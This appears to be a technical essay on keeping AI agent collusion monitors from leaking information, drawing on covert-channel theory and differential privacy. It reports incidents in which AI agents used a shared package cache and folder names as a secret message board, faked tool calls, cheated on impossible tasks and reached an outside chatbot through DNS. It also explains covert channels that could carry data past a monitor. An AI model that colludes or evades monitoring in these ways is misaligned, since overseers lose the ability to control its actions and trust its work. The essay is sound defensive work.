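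That conclusion may not hold for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office wrote that the company had described the model as "less monitorable", and asked how technical changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" will affect records of its reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, investigators will see less of that reasoning even if they have every transcript.

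Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from a single internal document when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Then, in October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

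METR again had extensive access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

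Deeper access thus gave METR better evidence, but the public could check less of it. This is probably hard to avoid, since an investigator who sees more also sees more trade secrets. Because METR has the right to say that redactions mattered, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Businesses that use AI agents usually have far less access than METR did. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and kept the raw chain of thought private. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* lists competitive advantage as one reason. A rival that collects enough raw reasoning can train its own model on it. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning without training it to look acceptable, and did not want to show users the unfiltered result. According to Anthropic's documentation for its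 Claude 4 models, released in 2025, customers similarly get a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software can send the encrypted copy back so the model can continue where it left off, but the customer can't read it.

Suppose seller A's agent runs on one company's model and seller B's on another's. An auditor hired by the marketplace might get both sellers' consent and still receive only summaries of the agents' reasoning. If the reasoning of B's agent includes "if A drops, match it for five rounds", a summary could easily reduce this to "considers competitor pricing", which would remove the best evidence of a cartel. METR's experience with its AI analysts shows that a summary can omit what an investigator needs even when the summariser is told to look for misconduct.

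Each provider could monitor its own model's raw reasoning and report what it finds, but neither would see A's and B's reasoning together. The marketplace could instead require agents built on open-weight models. Owners can run these models themselves, so they could give an auditor the full reasoning and the activations. The sellers would then have to give up the strongest commercial models.

### What the law requires

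Outside access to developers' systems has so far been mostly voluntary. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so rules written for public products may miss the risks of internal use. The relevant laws they name include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so the account of what an agent did comes from its own developer.

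Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could examine whether a company keeps records of its agents' reasoning and responds to alerts, but they would usually come too late to stop an incident that unfolds over a few days.

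*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could react faster because they would already be there, and they would not need an invitation after each incident, which would answer the critics' complaint about relying on goodwill. Senator Blumenthal's office also called for mandatory independent audits under another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. All these measures target AI developers, so they would probably not help a marketplace operator that wants to read the reasoning of its sellers' agents.

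### Two kinds of confidentiality

Most of the restrictions above protect the developer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for such material. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules mainly guard against someone mentioning confidential information in conversation or leaving it in the wrong computer system.

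Protecting a provider's trade secrets and keeping agents from learning about one another are different tasks, and rules that achieve one can fail at the other. An auditor could replace agent B's raw reasoning with the paraphrase "B will answer any price cut with cuts of its own". This would protect the provider's model from copying, but agent A would learn from it what it needs to know to sustain a cartel. A detail about how the provider trained B's model, on the other hand, might be a valuable trade secret but useless to A.

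The OpenAI investigation carried little risk of passing secrets between the agents it studied, because the company had already deactivated the main model. But any later agent with web access could read the public report, which explains how the agents learned to fake their tool calls. A right to redact intellectual property gives a company no particular reason to remove that explanation. In a live marketplace, the risk would be more immediate, because an AI analyst could obey every rule about trade secrets and still leak one agent's plan to another.

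## Separating the monitor's records from the agents

OpenAI meant the agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests to work in isolation, each in its own sandbox, but they all got their software packages from the same Artifactory server. OpenAI had set up the server so that agents would not contact public sites directly. However, Artifactory caches what its users fetch and does not hide one user's activity from another. According to METR, some agents that were looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, noticed paths in the cache that other users had fetched and realised that other agents were working in parallel. One agent set up a message board on the server. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched eventually took part.

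The cache was in practice an activity log that the agents could read, though nobody had built it to watch them. It contained very little about any agent's work, but it revealed that other agents existed and where to find them, which was enough to start the coordination. A collusion monitor's log would reveal far more.

OpenAI had already tried to close this route once. In May, agents left one another notes using a login that OpenAI had deliberately given to many workloads. Before resuming the tests in July, the company removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. But agents still had a common place to read and write, and by July 8 they were exchanging messages in the names of folders, which required only the permissions for installing packages. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents while the earlier message board was running,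 so they may have had some idea of what to look for.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied leaks like this for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can give private data to someone else's program and be sure that the program passes none of it to its owner. In the two-seller marketplace, the monitor is the program, seller B is the customer, and agent A is the party that must not receive the data. Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because the customer can see the answer but usually has no sign that data has leaked.

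Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where one program writes and another can later read, like the folder names in Artifactory. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, since a program could encode private data in the amount it charges. A strict format for bills can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more work. Covert channels include effects such as the load on a shared computer. If the monitor uses more computing power whenever B's reasoning is long, and A runs on the same machine, A could notice the slowdown. A program designed to leak can get a message through any such effect, however small and noisy, although it may take a very long time.

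Total isolation would prevent all of this, because a program that keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program cannot leak. Lampson considered isolation impractical even for ordinary software, because reading a file or waiting for processor time already involves the operating system. It would not work for a collusion monitor, which has to remember earlier rounds and report to somebody.

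Under Lampson's more practical rule, the customer must determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. A monitor could follow the rule by checking every agent on a fixed schedule and using the same amount of computing power each time. Every check would then take as long as the slowest one. If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, which uses fewer resources.

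### Testing whether B's plan affects A

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the noninterference standard its precise form. They model a system as a machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with B's commands deleted. B does not interfere with A if, for every possible w,

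what A sees after w = what A sees after p(w).

This is too strict for a marketplace, because A is allowed to see B's posted price. But Goguen and Meseguer also let designers apply the condition to particular commands. Suppose B writes "high" in its private plan, the monitor reads the plan, B posts its price, and A looks at the marketplace. The test removes only the first step and keeps the posted price the same. If A sees the same thing with and without that step in every possible sequence, B's plan does not interfere with A. If the monitor saves its notes in a folder that A can list, the system fails the test even when A can't open the notes, because removing the step may change their size.

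Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users "invisible" if nothing the group does affects what anyone else sees. A monitor that only records could be invisible in this sense, but one that blocks prices or warns agents could not. Invisibility isn't enough to keep B's plan from A, because the plan could still leak through a cache the two agents share, separate from the monitor.

The condition covers only the outputs the designer includes in the model. If the model includes the text on A's screen but not when it appears, a system can meet the condition and still leak information through timing. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude what users can infer from information they are allowed to have, so A may still guess B's plan from B's past prices.

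Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the test has to compare how likely each output is, instead of comparing two single outputs. Pandey and colleagues explain that this requires records that pair each secret with what followed it. An operator that controls the whole system could produce such records by rerunning rounds with B's plan changed. A few hundred reruns would probably reveal a leak that happens every round, but could easily miss one that happens once in 10,000 rounds.

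### The Chinese wall rule

Financial firms often advise companies that compete with each other, so they need rules about what each analyst may see. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash gave a mathematical version of these rules. It groups files by company and groups competing companies into "conflict of interest classes".

Suppose a firm holds files on a bank and two oil companies, X and Y. A new analyst may open any of them. Once the analyst has opened X's files, the system blocks access to Y's, because X and Y compete. The bank's files stay available. If the analyst had started with Y, the system would have blocked X's files. The system therefore has to record everything each analyst has read.

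Confidential facts can still leak if only reading is restricted. Suppose one analyst has read the files of X and the bank, and another has read those of Y and the bank. If the first copies a fact about X into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore add the rule that an analyst may write to a company's files only if the analyst cannot read confidential information about any other company.

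Applied strictly, these rules would prohibit a collusion monitor. Sellers A and B compete, so a monitor that had read A's plan would not be allowed to read B's. A marketplace could run a separate monitor for each seller, much as a firm needs at least one analyst for each company in its largest conflict class, but then neither monitor could compare A's reasoning with B's.

It makes more sense to exempt the monitor from the reading rule and keep the writing rule. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, showed that under the writing rule, anyone who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. Sandhu considered this unacceptable for consultants, who have to write reports. It is nearly ideal for a monitor, which could read both sellers' plans but leave nothing where either agent might find it. The monitor needs only one exception, a separate store for its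 reports that the overseer can read and the agents cannot.

Sandhu handled consultants by applying different rules to people and to the programs they run. A consultant may work for both a bank and an oil company, but each running program may handle only one client's data. The firm trusts the consultant not to leak information, but a program might contain hidden code that leaks it. An AI monitor should probably count as a program, because the text it reads from agents can influence what it does. People could still leak information, and Sandhu noted that no computer system can stop a dishonest consultant from doing so by phone.

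Brewer and Nash let everyone read "sanitised" information, data disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. They assume there is enough data to make this possible, but two sellers don't provide enough. If the monitor publishes an average planned price of 1.70 and A's own plan is 1.48, A can work out that B's plan is 1.92.

### Why one-way logs still leak

An agent that writes to a log it can't read usually still needs to know that each record has arrived, so acknowledgements have to travel from the log back to the agent, which is the direction the log is meant to block. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, addressed this problem for computers that send messages to more highly classified ones. Without acknowledgements, the sender can't tell whether a message was lost or the receiver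 has crashed. The receiver could collect messages from the sender's side instead, but then the sender wouldn't know when it was safe to delete them.

If the secret side sends acknowledgements, a program there can signal by choosing when to send them. For example, a delay of θ could mean 0 and a delay of 2θ could mean 1. This code carries about 0.69/θ bits per unit of time. Codes with many different delays can approach 1/θ, which is 1,000 bits a second when θ is one millisecond.

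The pump is a device between the two computers that stores messages in a buffer. It acknowledges a message as soon as the message is in the buffer, even if the receiver has not collected it yet, so the sender normally learns nothing about how fast the receiver is working. But when the buffer is full, the pump has to wait for the receiver to make room, and the receiver again controls the timing of the acknowledgements.

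The pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement to keep the buffer from filling up. The average delay follows the receiver's recent speed, so the sender slows down to match. The delay has no fixed maximum. If it did, the receiver could send a clear signal by waiting longer than the maximum.

Kang and Moskowitz calculate that this divides the worst-case leakage by n, the number of messages the buffer can hold. If an acknowledgement takes at least one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10. They also expect almost no loss of speed in normal use, because a sender can't outpace the receiver for long. Both results come from analysis, and the paper reports no measurements. The researchers judge, but don't prove, that the limit holds when the receiver signals by changing only its average speed.

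The pump would be poor protection against a monitor that deliberately signals to A, because even ten bits a second is 36,000 bits an hour, and B's next price takes only one bit to send. It would work much better with an honest monitor that is sometimes slow, since the buffer would hide most of the variation in its timing and A would have no agreed code for reading the rest. An operator that suspects its monitor could send acknowledgements only at fixed times and make the buffer large enough never to fill. This would remove the timing signal but make agents wait, sometimes unnecessarily.

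If several agents share a pump, heavy logging by B could also delay A's acknowledgements, creating a channel between them that doesn't depend on the monitor. In *A network pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996) extended the design to networks, where they had to balance covert channels against congestion and fairness. The laboratory built the pump, but a later history by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck describes difficulties manufacturing and certifying it.

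### Logs, caches and memory in agent systems

The safest arrangement is an append-only log that no agent can read, change or delete. The software that runs the agents should write the records, since an agent that writes its own can leave things out. When the log is unavailable, the operator has to choose between stopping the agents, which delays their work, and letting them continue unrecorded, which leaves them without oversight for that period.

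Each agent should also have its own login, memory and cache. Separate logins are easy to set up, but the July incident showed that they achieve little if agents can still write to a shared location. Separate caches can take a lot of storage and time. If 1,200 agents each need the same 500 megabytes of packages, their caches would take up 600 gigabytes instead of half a gigabyte, and every agent would have to wait for its own downloads.

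A simpler option is one shared library of packages that the operator fills in advance and no agent can change. If the server also hides its access records, A can see no trace of B's downloads except perhaps a slight change in speed. But an agent that needs a missing package has to wait for a person to add it, and agents that can't finish their task may look for another way, as they did in July.

Separating memory has a less obvious drawback, because agents often do better work when they share what they have learned. On the July message board, some agents with identical tasks worked together on the intended solution, and METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Most of the group's effort went into cheating, but an authorised team could benefit from sharing in the same way. OpenAI accepts in its report that communication between agents is not inherently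 a problem.

Idowu and colleagues propose removing shared memory and communication channels after an operator has detected collusion. They warn that penalties that are too harsh could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation. Waiting for evidence preserves more of that cooperation, but removing the channels may come too late, because agents that already know about one another can look for a replacement. In July they found one within days. It is probably better to separate competitors from the start and let agents with the same owner share, so that A's pricing and stock agents could use a common memory that B's agents can't reach.

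The monitor also needs a separate context, which is the text a language model works from when it writes. If the same conversation is used to check B's plan and answer A's questions, any answer to A could depend on B's plan. A separate monitor has to process each agent's text again, which takes more computation. It also can't ask an agent to clarify something without revealing what it noticed.

### Restricting what agents can write

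Competing or mutually untrusted agents sometimes have to exchange messages, and telling them to keep private information out does not work reliably. In the incident-routing experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the prompt prohibited the honest sender from disclosing private administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages still contained at least one. The researchers estimate that its output carried up to 0.26 bits of information about a private yes-or-no field.

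They then put a simple filter between the sender and the receiver. The filter reads the message, identifies which of the 16 routes it names, and replaces the whole text with a fixed label for that route. If it can't find a valid route, it sends a "reject" label. With 17 possible labels, a message can carry at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits.

That cap alone would not protect the private field, since 4.1 bits is enough to carry an extra yes or no. The field is protected because each incident has a correct route. When the sender routes correctly, the label depends only on the route and reveals nothing else about the field. The sender can leak only by choosing a wrong route. If it does this in a fraction ε of cases, and the field is equally likely to be yes or no for every route, the leakage is at most 2ε bits.

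The leaky sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.40%. At that error rate, it could leak at most 0.028 bits per message, and a receiver guessing the private field would be right at most 51.4% of the time. When the researchers measured the actual leakage through the sender's own code, it fell from 1 bit to about 0.0006 bits. The honest sender made fewer errors, so its limit is about 0.022 bits, compared with the 0.26 bits it could leak in free text.

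The limit applies even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. It also makes leakage observable to an operator, because a sender has to make more routing mistakes to leak more. If each message depends only on its own incident, leaks across 100 messages could still total as much as 2.8 bits about 100 private fields. The limit is weaker when the field is not evenly balanced. The general formula, h₂(ε) + ε log₂ 16, gives 0.163 bits for the same error rate.

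The filter did not change any routing decision in 57,344 comparisons, so this receiver lost nothing it used. But the filter removes the short summary of each incident in the original messages, which an agent might need if it has to repair the fault and not just route it. Negotiation, joint planning and code review depend even more on free text, and Pandey and colleagues say their method does not cover receivers that need it.

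The 2ε limit does not apply to prices because, while an incident has a correct route, a seller has no single correct price that an operator could check against. A marketplace could still restrict sellers to eight price levels, so that a posted price would convey at most three bits a round. But sellers could then not pass on small changes in their costs, and A and B could still signal "high" or "low".

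## How alerts and interventions reveal other agents' secrets

Even if no agent can reach the monitor's records, an agent can learn from what the monitor does. Suppose the monitor compares the plans of agents A and B and warns A whenever they match. If B had planned something else, A would not have received the warning, so B's secret has changed what A sees. Strict noninterference prohibits this. A monitor can meet that standard by never acting, or by basing its responses to A only on A's own private state. But a collusion monitor has to compare the two agents, and acting on that comparison always reveals something, so its designers can only choose how much it reveals.

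### What one alert per round gives away

Suppose that in every round, A and B each independently flip a fair coin to choose whether to plan a high or a low price. They quote prices to customers privately, so neither sees the other's price even afterwards. The monitor alerts both agents whenever their plans match.

A knows its own plan, so when it has planned high, it can infer from an alert that B also planned high, and from silence that B planned low. Either way, A's uncertainty about B's plan falls from 1 bit to zero. The monitor leaks 1 bit a round, or 20 bits in 20 rounds, and B learns just as much about A. The two agents weren't colluding, but the monitor has given them a way to check on each other every round, which is one of the things a cartel needs.

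An auditor could easily miss this leak because the alerts reveal B's plan only to someone who also knows A's. Half of all rounds produce an alert whether B plans high or low, so comparing the alerts with B's plans would show no connection.

A more sensible monitor would ignore matching low prices and send an alert only when both agents plan high prices. A then learns nothing in the rounds when it plans a low price, so the average leak falls to half a bit. But A can plan a high price every round to learn B's planned price, and then change its own price before quoting it. The marketplace can make this more expensive by holding agents to the plans they had when the alert went out.

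These figures assume that A knows the rule behind the alerts. Otherwise, A would have to work it out from experience, which is harder if it never sees B's prices. If the marketplace posts all prices at the end of each round, A can learn the rule more easily, but the monitor can protect the plans by waiting until after the posting, when alerts give A no new information about that round's prices.

### Noisier and rarer alerts

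The monitor can also add noise. Suppose it flips each round's signal with probability 0.1, sending an alert when it should stay silent or the reverse. The leak falls to 1 − h₂(0.1), or about 0.53 bits a round, the same as for the status light that was right nine times in ten. Over 20 rounds, the leak is 10.6 bits. But the monitor now misses a tenth of the matches and raises false alerts in a tenth of the other rounds.

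Noise protects B much less if B's plan stays the same from round to round. Pandey and colleagues warn that rounds can't be treated as independent when a private fact persists across them. If B plans high every round, A can take a majority vote over five noisy signals and be right 99% of the time.

Reporting less often works much better. Suppose the monitor says nothing for 20 rounds and then reports only whether at least 15 of the plans matched. For two agents choosing by coin flip, the number of ways to get 15 or more matches is

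15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700,

out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. The report is therefore positive with probability 0.021, and it reveals h₂(0.021), or about 0.145 bits in all. It still catches most collusion of this kind. If two agents match 90% of the time, the report will be positive with probability 0.989.

The 0.145 bits is an average over two very different outcomes. A negative report reveals almost nothing, because A expected it. After a positive report, A can guess that B's plan in any given round matched its own and be right 77% of the time. Innocent agents would rarely get a positive report, but the few who did would lose much more than 0.145 bits of privacy.

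The drawback of the single report is that nobody intervenes for 20 rounds. In Lee and Park's pricing game, a perfect cartel adds about 0.45 to the price, so a customer who bought once a round would overpay by about 9 in total before anyone acted. A compromise is to report every five rounds whether all five plans matched.

| What the monitor sends | Bits A learns in 20 rounds | First round in which anyone can act |
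|---|---|---|
| Correct signal every round | 20 | 1 |
| Signal every round, flipped one time in ten | 10.6 | 1 |
| Report every 5 rounds on whether all 5 matched | 0.80 | 5 |
| One report on whether at least 15 of 20 matched | 0.145 | 20 |

Over the 20 rounds, the five-round reports catch the agents that match 90% of the time with a probability of 0.972, almost as reliably as the single report. But they also wrongly flag 12% of independent pairs, compared with 2% for the single report. Acting sooner on less evidence therefore harms innocent agents through both more false accusations and more leakage.

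### What a refusal reveals

A monitor or marketplace may also have to answer questions, and refusing to answer can reveal a secret too. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that applies equally to prices. Suppose a marketplace answers questions about three sellers' planned prices, but refuses whenever the answer would let someone work out any single price. A rival asks for the total, and the marketplace answers 15. The rival then asks for the highest price, and the marketplace refuses.

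The highest price must be at least 5, because the three add up to 15. If it were 7, the marketplace could safely say so, since the rival wouldn't know which seller had set it. Answering would reveal every seller's price only if the highest price is 5, because then all three are 5. So if the marketplace refuses to answer in order to protect the prices, the rival learns that all three are 5.

A refusal can also reveal secrets when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would reveal a value almost exactly. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so the asker knows they are both near 0 or both near 100. Then it reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be near 100, so the asker can infer that the first two are near 0 and the third is close to 50.

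*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes that a system decide whether to refuse a question without looking at the secret data. It may use only the earlier questions, the answers it gave and the new question. The asker knows these too, so it could work out the decision itself and learns nothing new from a refusal. In the first example, three prices that total 15 could all be 5, and in that case giving the highest price would reveal all three. The system would therefore refuse the second question whatever the prices were. The drawback is that it refuses many questions it could have answered safely.

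This rule is useful when agents or their owners ask the monitor to explain its actions. Suppose the marketplace gives A a full explanation whenever a warning concerned only A's own conduct, and declines to explain whenever the warning involved B. A could then infer from a refusal that B was involved. Under a simulatable policy, the marketplace would decline every request or give every agent the same explanation, such as a copy of the published rules. This is hard on innocent sellers, who can't properly challenge a warning they don't understand. It would help to let them appeal to a person who can see the evidence but may not pass it on, as long as the appeal's outcome doesn't reveal the same information.

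The same test applies to interventions. If the marketplace freezes any price more than 30% above last month's average, A can predict the freeze from public data, so it learns nothing about B's plan. But a freeze that depends on B's plan fails the test, because A doesn't have the information to predict it.

### Joint differential privacy

A less strict standard, based on differential privacy, lets B's secret affect what happens to A, but only slightly. Differential privacy is the usual formal standard for publishing statistics about people. It requires that changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses. The signal that is flipped 10% of the time has an ε of about 2.2, because a given signal is up to nine times as likely under one of B's plans as under the other.

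Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for a system that gives each party its own instruction. If it covered all the instructions together, a party's instruction could hardly depend on that party's own data, and so would be useless to it. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem in a system that recommends an action to each player in a game. Its solution, joint differential privacy, protects each party's data in the instructions sent to everyone else, but not in the party's own instruction.

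Let M be the monitor's rule for turning everyone's private data into instructions. Let tᵢ and tᵢ′ be any two possible versions of party i's data, and let t₋ᵢ be everyone else's data, which stays fixed. M(…)₋ᵢ means the instructions to everyone except i. The rule satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy if, for every party i and every set S of possible instructions to the others,

P[M(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

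The small number δ allows for rare failures. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, switching B's plan from low to high can raise the probability of any set of instructions to the other agents by at most 10.5%. This holds even if all the other agents pool their instructions to learn about B.

The definition allows A's instruction to depend to any degree on A's own private state. If A's notes contain a plan to punish B for cutting prices, the monitor can block A's price because of that note. This could be enough to stop a cartel whose members write down their strategy, though A learns from the block what kind of note the monitor looks for.

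Without such a note, joint differential privacy leaves a collusion monitor very little room to act on a match between two sellers' plans, which is what the monitor exists to do. Suppose agent A plans a high price, and the monitor blocks it 1% of the time when agent B plans a low one. At an ε of 0.1, the monitor can block A's price at most 1.1% of the time when B also plans a high price. Blocking 90% of the matching high prices would require an ε of at least 4.5, which gives hardly any protection.

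It works much better in large groups, where each party has only a small effect on the total. The recommendation system by Kearns and colleagues relies on this. In the games they study, the error in its recommendations is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of players, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many players.

The simplest way to meet the standard is the billboard model, as Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013) call it in *Private Matchings and Allocations*. The system publishes one noisy signal for everyone, and each party works out its own instruction from that signal and its own data. The "billboard lemma", restated in *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015), guarantees that if the public signal is differentially private, the instructions together are jointly differentially private.

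A marketplace with 1,000 sellers could use a billboard to publish how many plan a high price. With an ε of 0.1, it would add noise that moves the count up or down by 10 on average. If the published count passed 900, every seller planning a high price would have to justify that price by its own costs. An error of 10 hardly matters among 1,000 sellers. With two sellers, the true count is 0, 1 or 2, so the same noise would make the published count meaningless.

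Hsu and colleagues found a similar limit in assigning goods to buyers without revealing who wants what. Their method works well when there are enough identical copies of each good, but they proved that no jointly private method does when there are too few. If there is only one copy, a buyer who doesn't get it can infer that somebody else wanted it. Their proof doesn't cover collusion monitors, but the difficulty is much the same as with two sellers.

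Another weakness of joint differential privacy here is that it protects B only while B keeps its own instruction private, and colluders may be willing to share theirs. A and B could then compare their warnings and work out what the monitor had noticed about them, although an innocent seller C would still be protected.

### Protecting only the innocent

The standard also protects colluders as much as everyone else, which a marketplace may not want. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, divide people into a targeted group, such as terrorists, and a protected group. An investigator can see who has contact with whom and wants to find the targets, but can investigate only some people. The researchers assume that outsiders may notice any action against a target, so the list of targets found must reveal little about any protected person's contacts, although it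 may reveal a great deal about the targets.

The method starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets it finds. This step needs no random noise, because the protected people's contacts don't affect which connected group of targets it finds. When the investigator needs a new starting point, the method ranks the remaining people by how closely they are connected to the known targets, and adds noise to the ranking so that no protected person's contacts affect it much. In tests on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as the version without noise.

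This seems a better fit for a large marketplace than treating all sellers alike. The monitor could suspend confirmed colluders openly and limit what the suspensions reveal about the others. But the model assumes that an investigation correctly identifies a person's group. An activation probe doesn't do that, so a person or a more careful test would have to confirm each case first. The method also doesn't hide which group a person belongs to, so a seller that the monitor investigates and clears needs other protection against gossip.

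### Alarms over many rounds

A privacy guarantee for one round weakens as the rounds add up. If each round has an ε of 0.1 and B's secret stays the same, the total after 20 rounds can reach 2. B's secret can then change the odds by a factor of up to 7.4, compared with 1.1 for a single round. How to account for this over a whole session is an open problem, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents. Leaks can also grow as agents pass work along a chain. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, conclude that limits on each agent can't guarantee privacy for the chain, so designers have to treat privacy as a property of the whole system.

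Privacy loss is easier to limit when alerts are rare. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) analyses a method that compares a series of noisy measurements with a noisy threshold and reports only whether each is above or below. Only the "above" reports use up the privacy budget. Such a monitor could therefore check thousands of rounds and use its budget mainly on the few alerts it sends. In the matching example, silence reveals so much because the rule has no noise and an alert is due in half of all rounds.

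A monitor can also let evidence build up instead of waiting for a fixed date. The standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running suspicion score. Suppose honest agents match half the time and colluders match 90% of the time. Each match adds ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to the score, and each mismatch subtracts about 1.61. The score resets to zero whenever it falls below zero. With an alert threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, honest agents trigger a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 rounds on average, and colluders trigger an alert after about 19 rounds.

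The timing of the alarm leaks information, though. The score can reach 6.9 by round 12 only if the plans matched in all twelve rounds. If the alarm sounds then and A knows the rule, A learns all twelve of B's plans.

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, add random noise to both the score and the threshold, so that changing the data from any single round has little effect on when the alarm sounds. They prove a formula for choosing the threshold and show how stronger privacy delays detection. For the two sellers with an ε of 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 84 to keep false alarms to one in 1,000 rounds. Colluders would then go unnoticed for around 200 rounds instead of 19. The formula is conservative, and simulations could probably justify a much lower threshold, but the delay would still be substantial. The guarantee also covers only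 one round at a time, so A can still infer from an alarm that B's plans have often matched its own.

The delay can be even longer if sellers don't trust the monitor and add noise to their data before sharing it. *Locally private online change point detection (2021)* studies a different statistical problem under this arrangement and finds that the delay grows with 1/α², where α corresponds to ε. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 would make the delay about 100 times as long.

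Noise may also help the party that has something to hide. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an audit as a game in which a developer knows how the auditor will add noise and responds to it. The auditor must decide in advance how to allocate its privacy budget and follow-up checks. Giving the most to the areas with the greatest harm is not always the best choice. Colluding agents could likewise move their coordination to whatever the monitor measures least precisely, so the monitor needs some follow-up checks that the agents can't predict.

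### Choosing how to intervene

The least revealing response is an alert that only a person can see. The agents learn nothing from it as long as nothing else changes, so the monitor shouldn't remove a tool A was using or start extra checks that slow A down. But the alert does no good until the person acts. The OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot through DNS kept running for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Once the person acts, the agents can learn from the action, though usually less than they would have learned from seeing every alert.

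A marketplace can make those actions less revealing by batching them, for instance by announcing all warnings and suspensions on Friday evening. A then can't tell which day's conduct led to a warning. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) apply a more flexible version to software, delaying a program's outputs so that their timing reveals no more than a set amount of information. A tighter limit makes the system slower. Neither approach hides the content of the warnings or outputs, so a Friday warning that names B would still leak information.

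Random audits reveal nothing through their timing, because the monitor chooses them without looking at anyone's secrets. If each round has a 5% chance of an audit, a cartel that lasts 20 rounds has a 64% chance of facing at least one. Random audits can also disguise audits prompted by suspicion. Suppose the monitor suspects A in 1% of rounds and audits it each time, and also audits A at random in 5% of the remaining rounds. When A is audited, it should infer about a 17% chance that the monitor suspected it. Without the random audits, A would be certain. But about five in six audits then fall on sellers the monitor didn't suspect, and each of those audits exposes private state to an auditor.

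A marketplace can disguise the cause of an intervention in a similar way. It already freezes prices because of typing errors, stock problems and suspected fraud. If every freeze comes with the same wording and lasts the same time, A can't easily tell that this one came from a comparison with B. A neutral message such as "price under review" would hide the cause without lying about it. The disguise fails if A can see that B's price froze at the same moment, so the marketplace should freeze the two at different times or include some unrelated sellers. Innocent sellers would lose some business from these measures, and the disguise works only if ordinary freezes are common enough.

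For suspected price collusion, silent alerts followed by scheduled action will usually be better than stopping agents at every alarm. If only about 8% of alarms are real, as with Mohsin and Rahman's best probe when collusion is rare, stopping at every alarm would interrupt about twelve harmless discussions for each collusive one. Waiting 20 rounds to confirm an alarm would allow only 1.6 rounds of overcharging on average, since most alarms are false, and customers can get refunds later.

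When agents appear to be breaking into another company's computers, the operator should shut them down at once, even at a considerable risk of a false alarm. The agents can do irreversible damage within an hour, and what they might learn from being stopped matters little by comparison.

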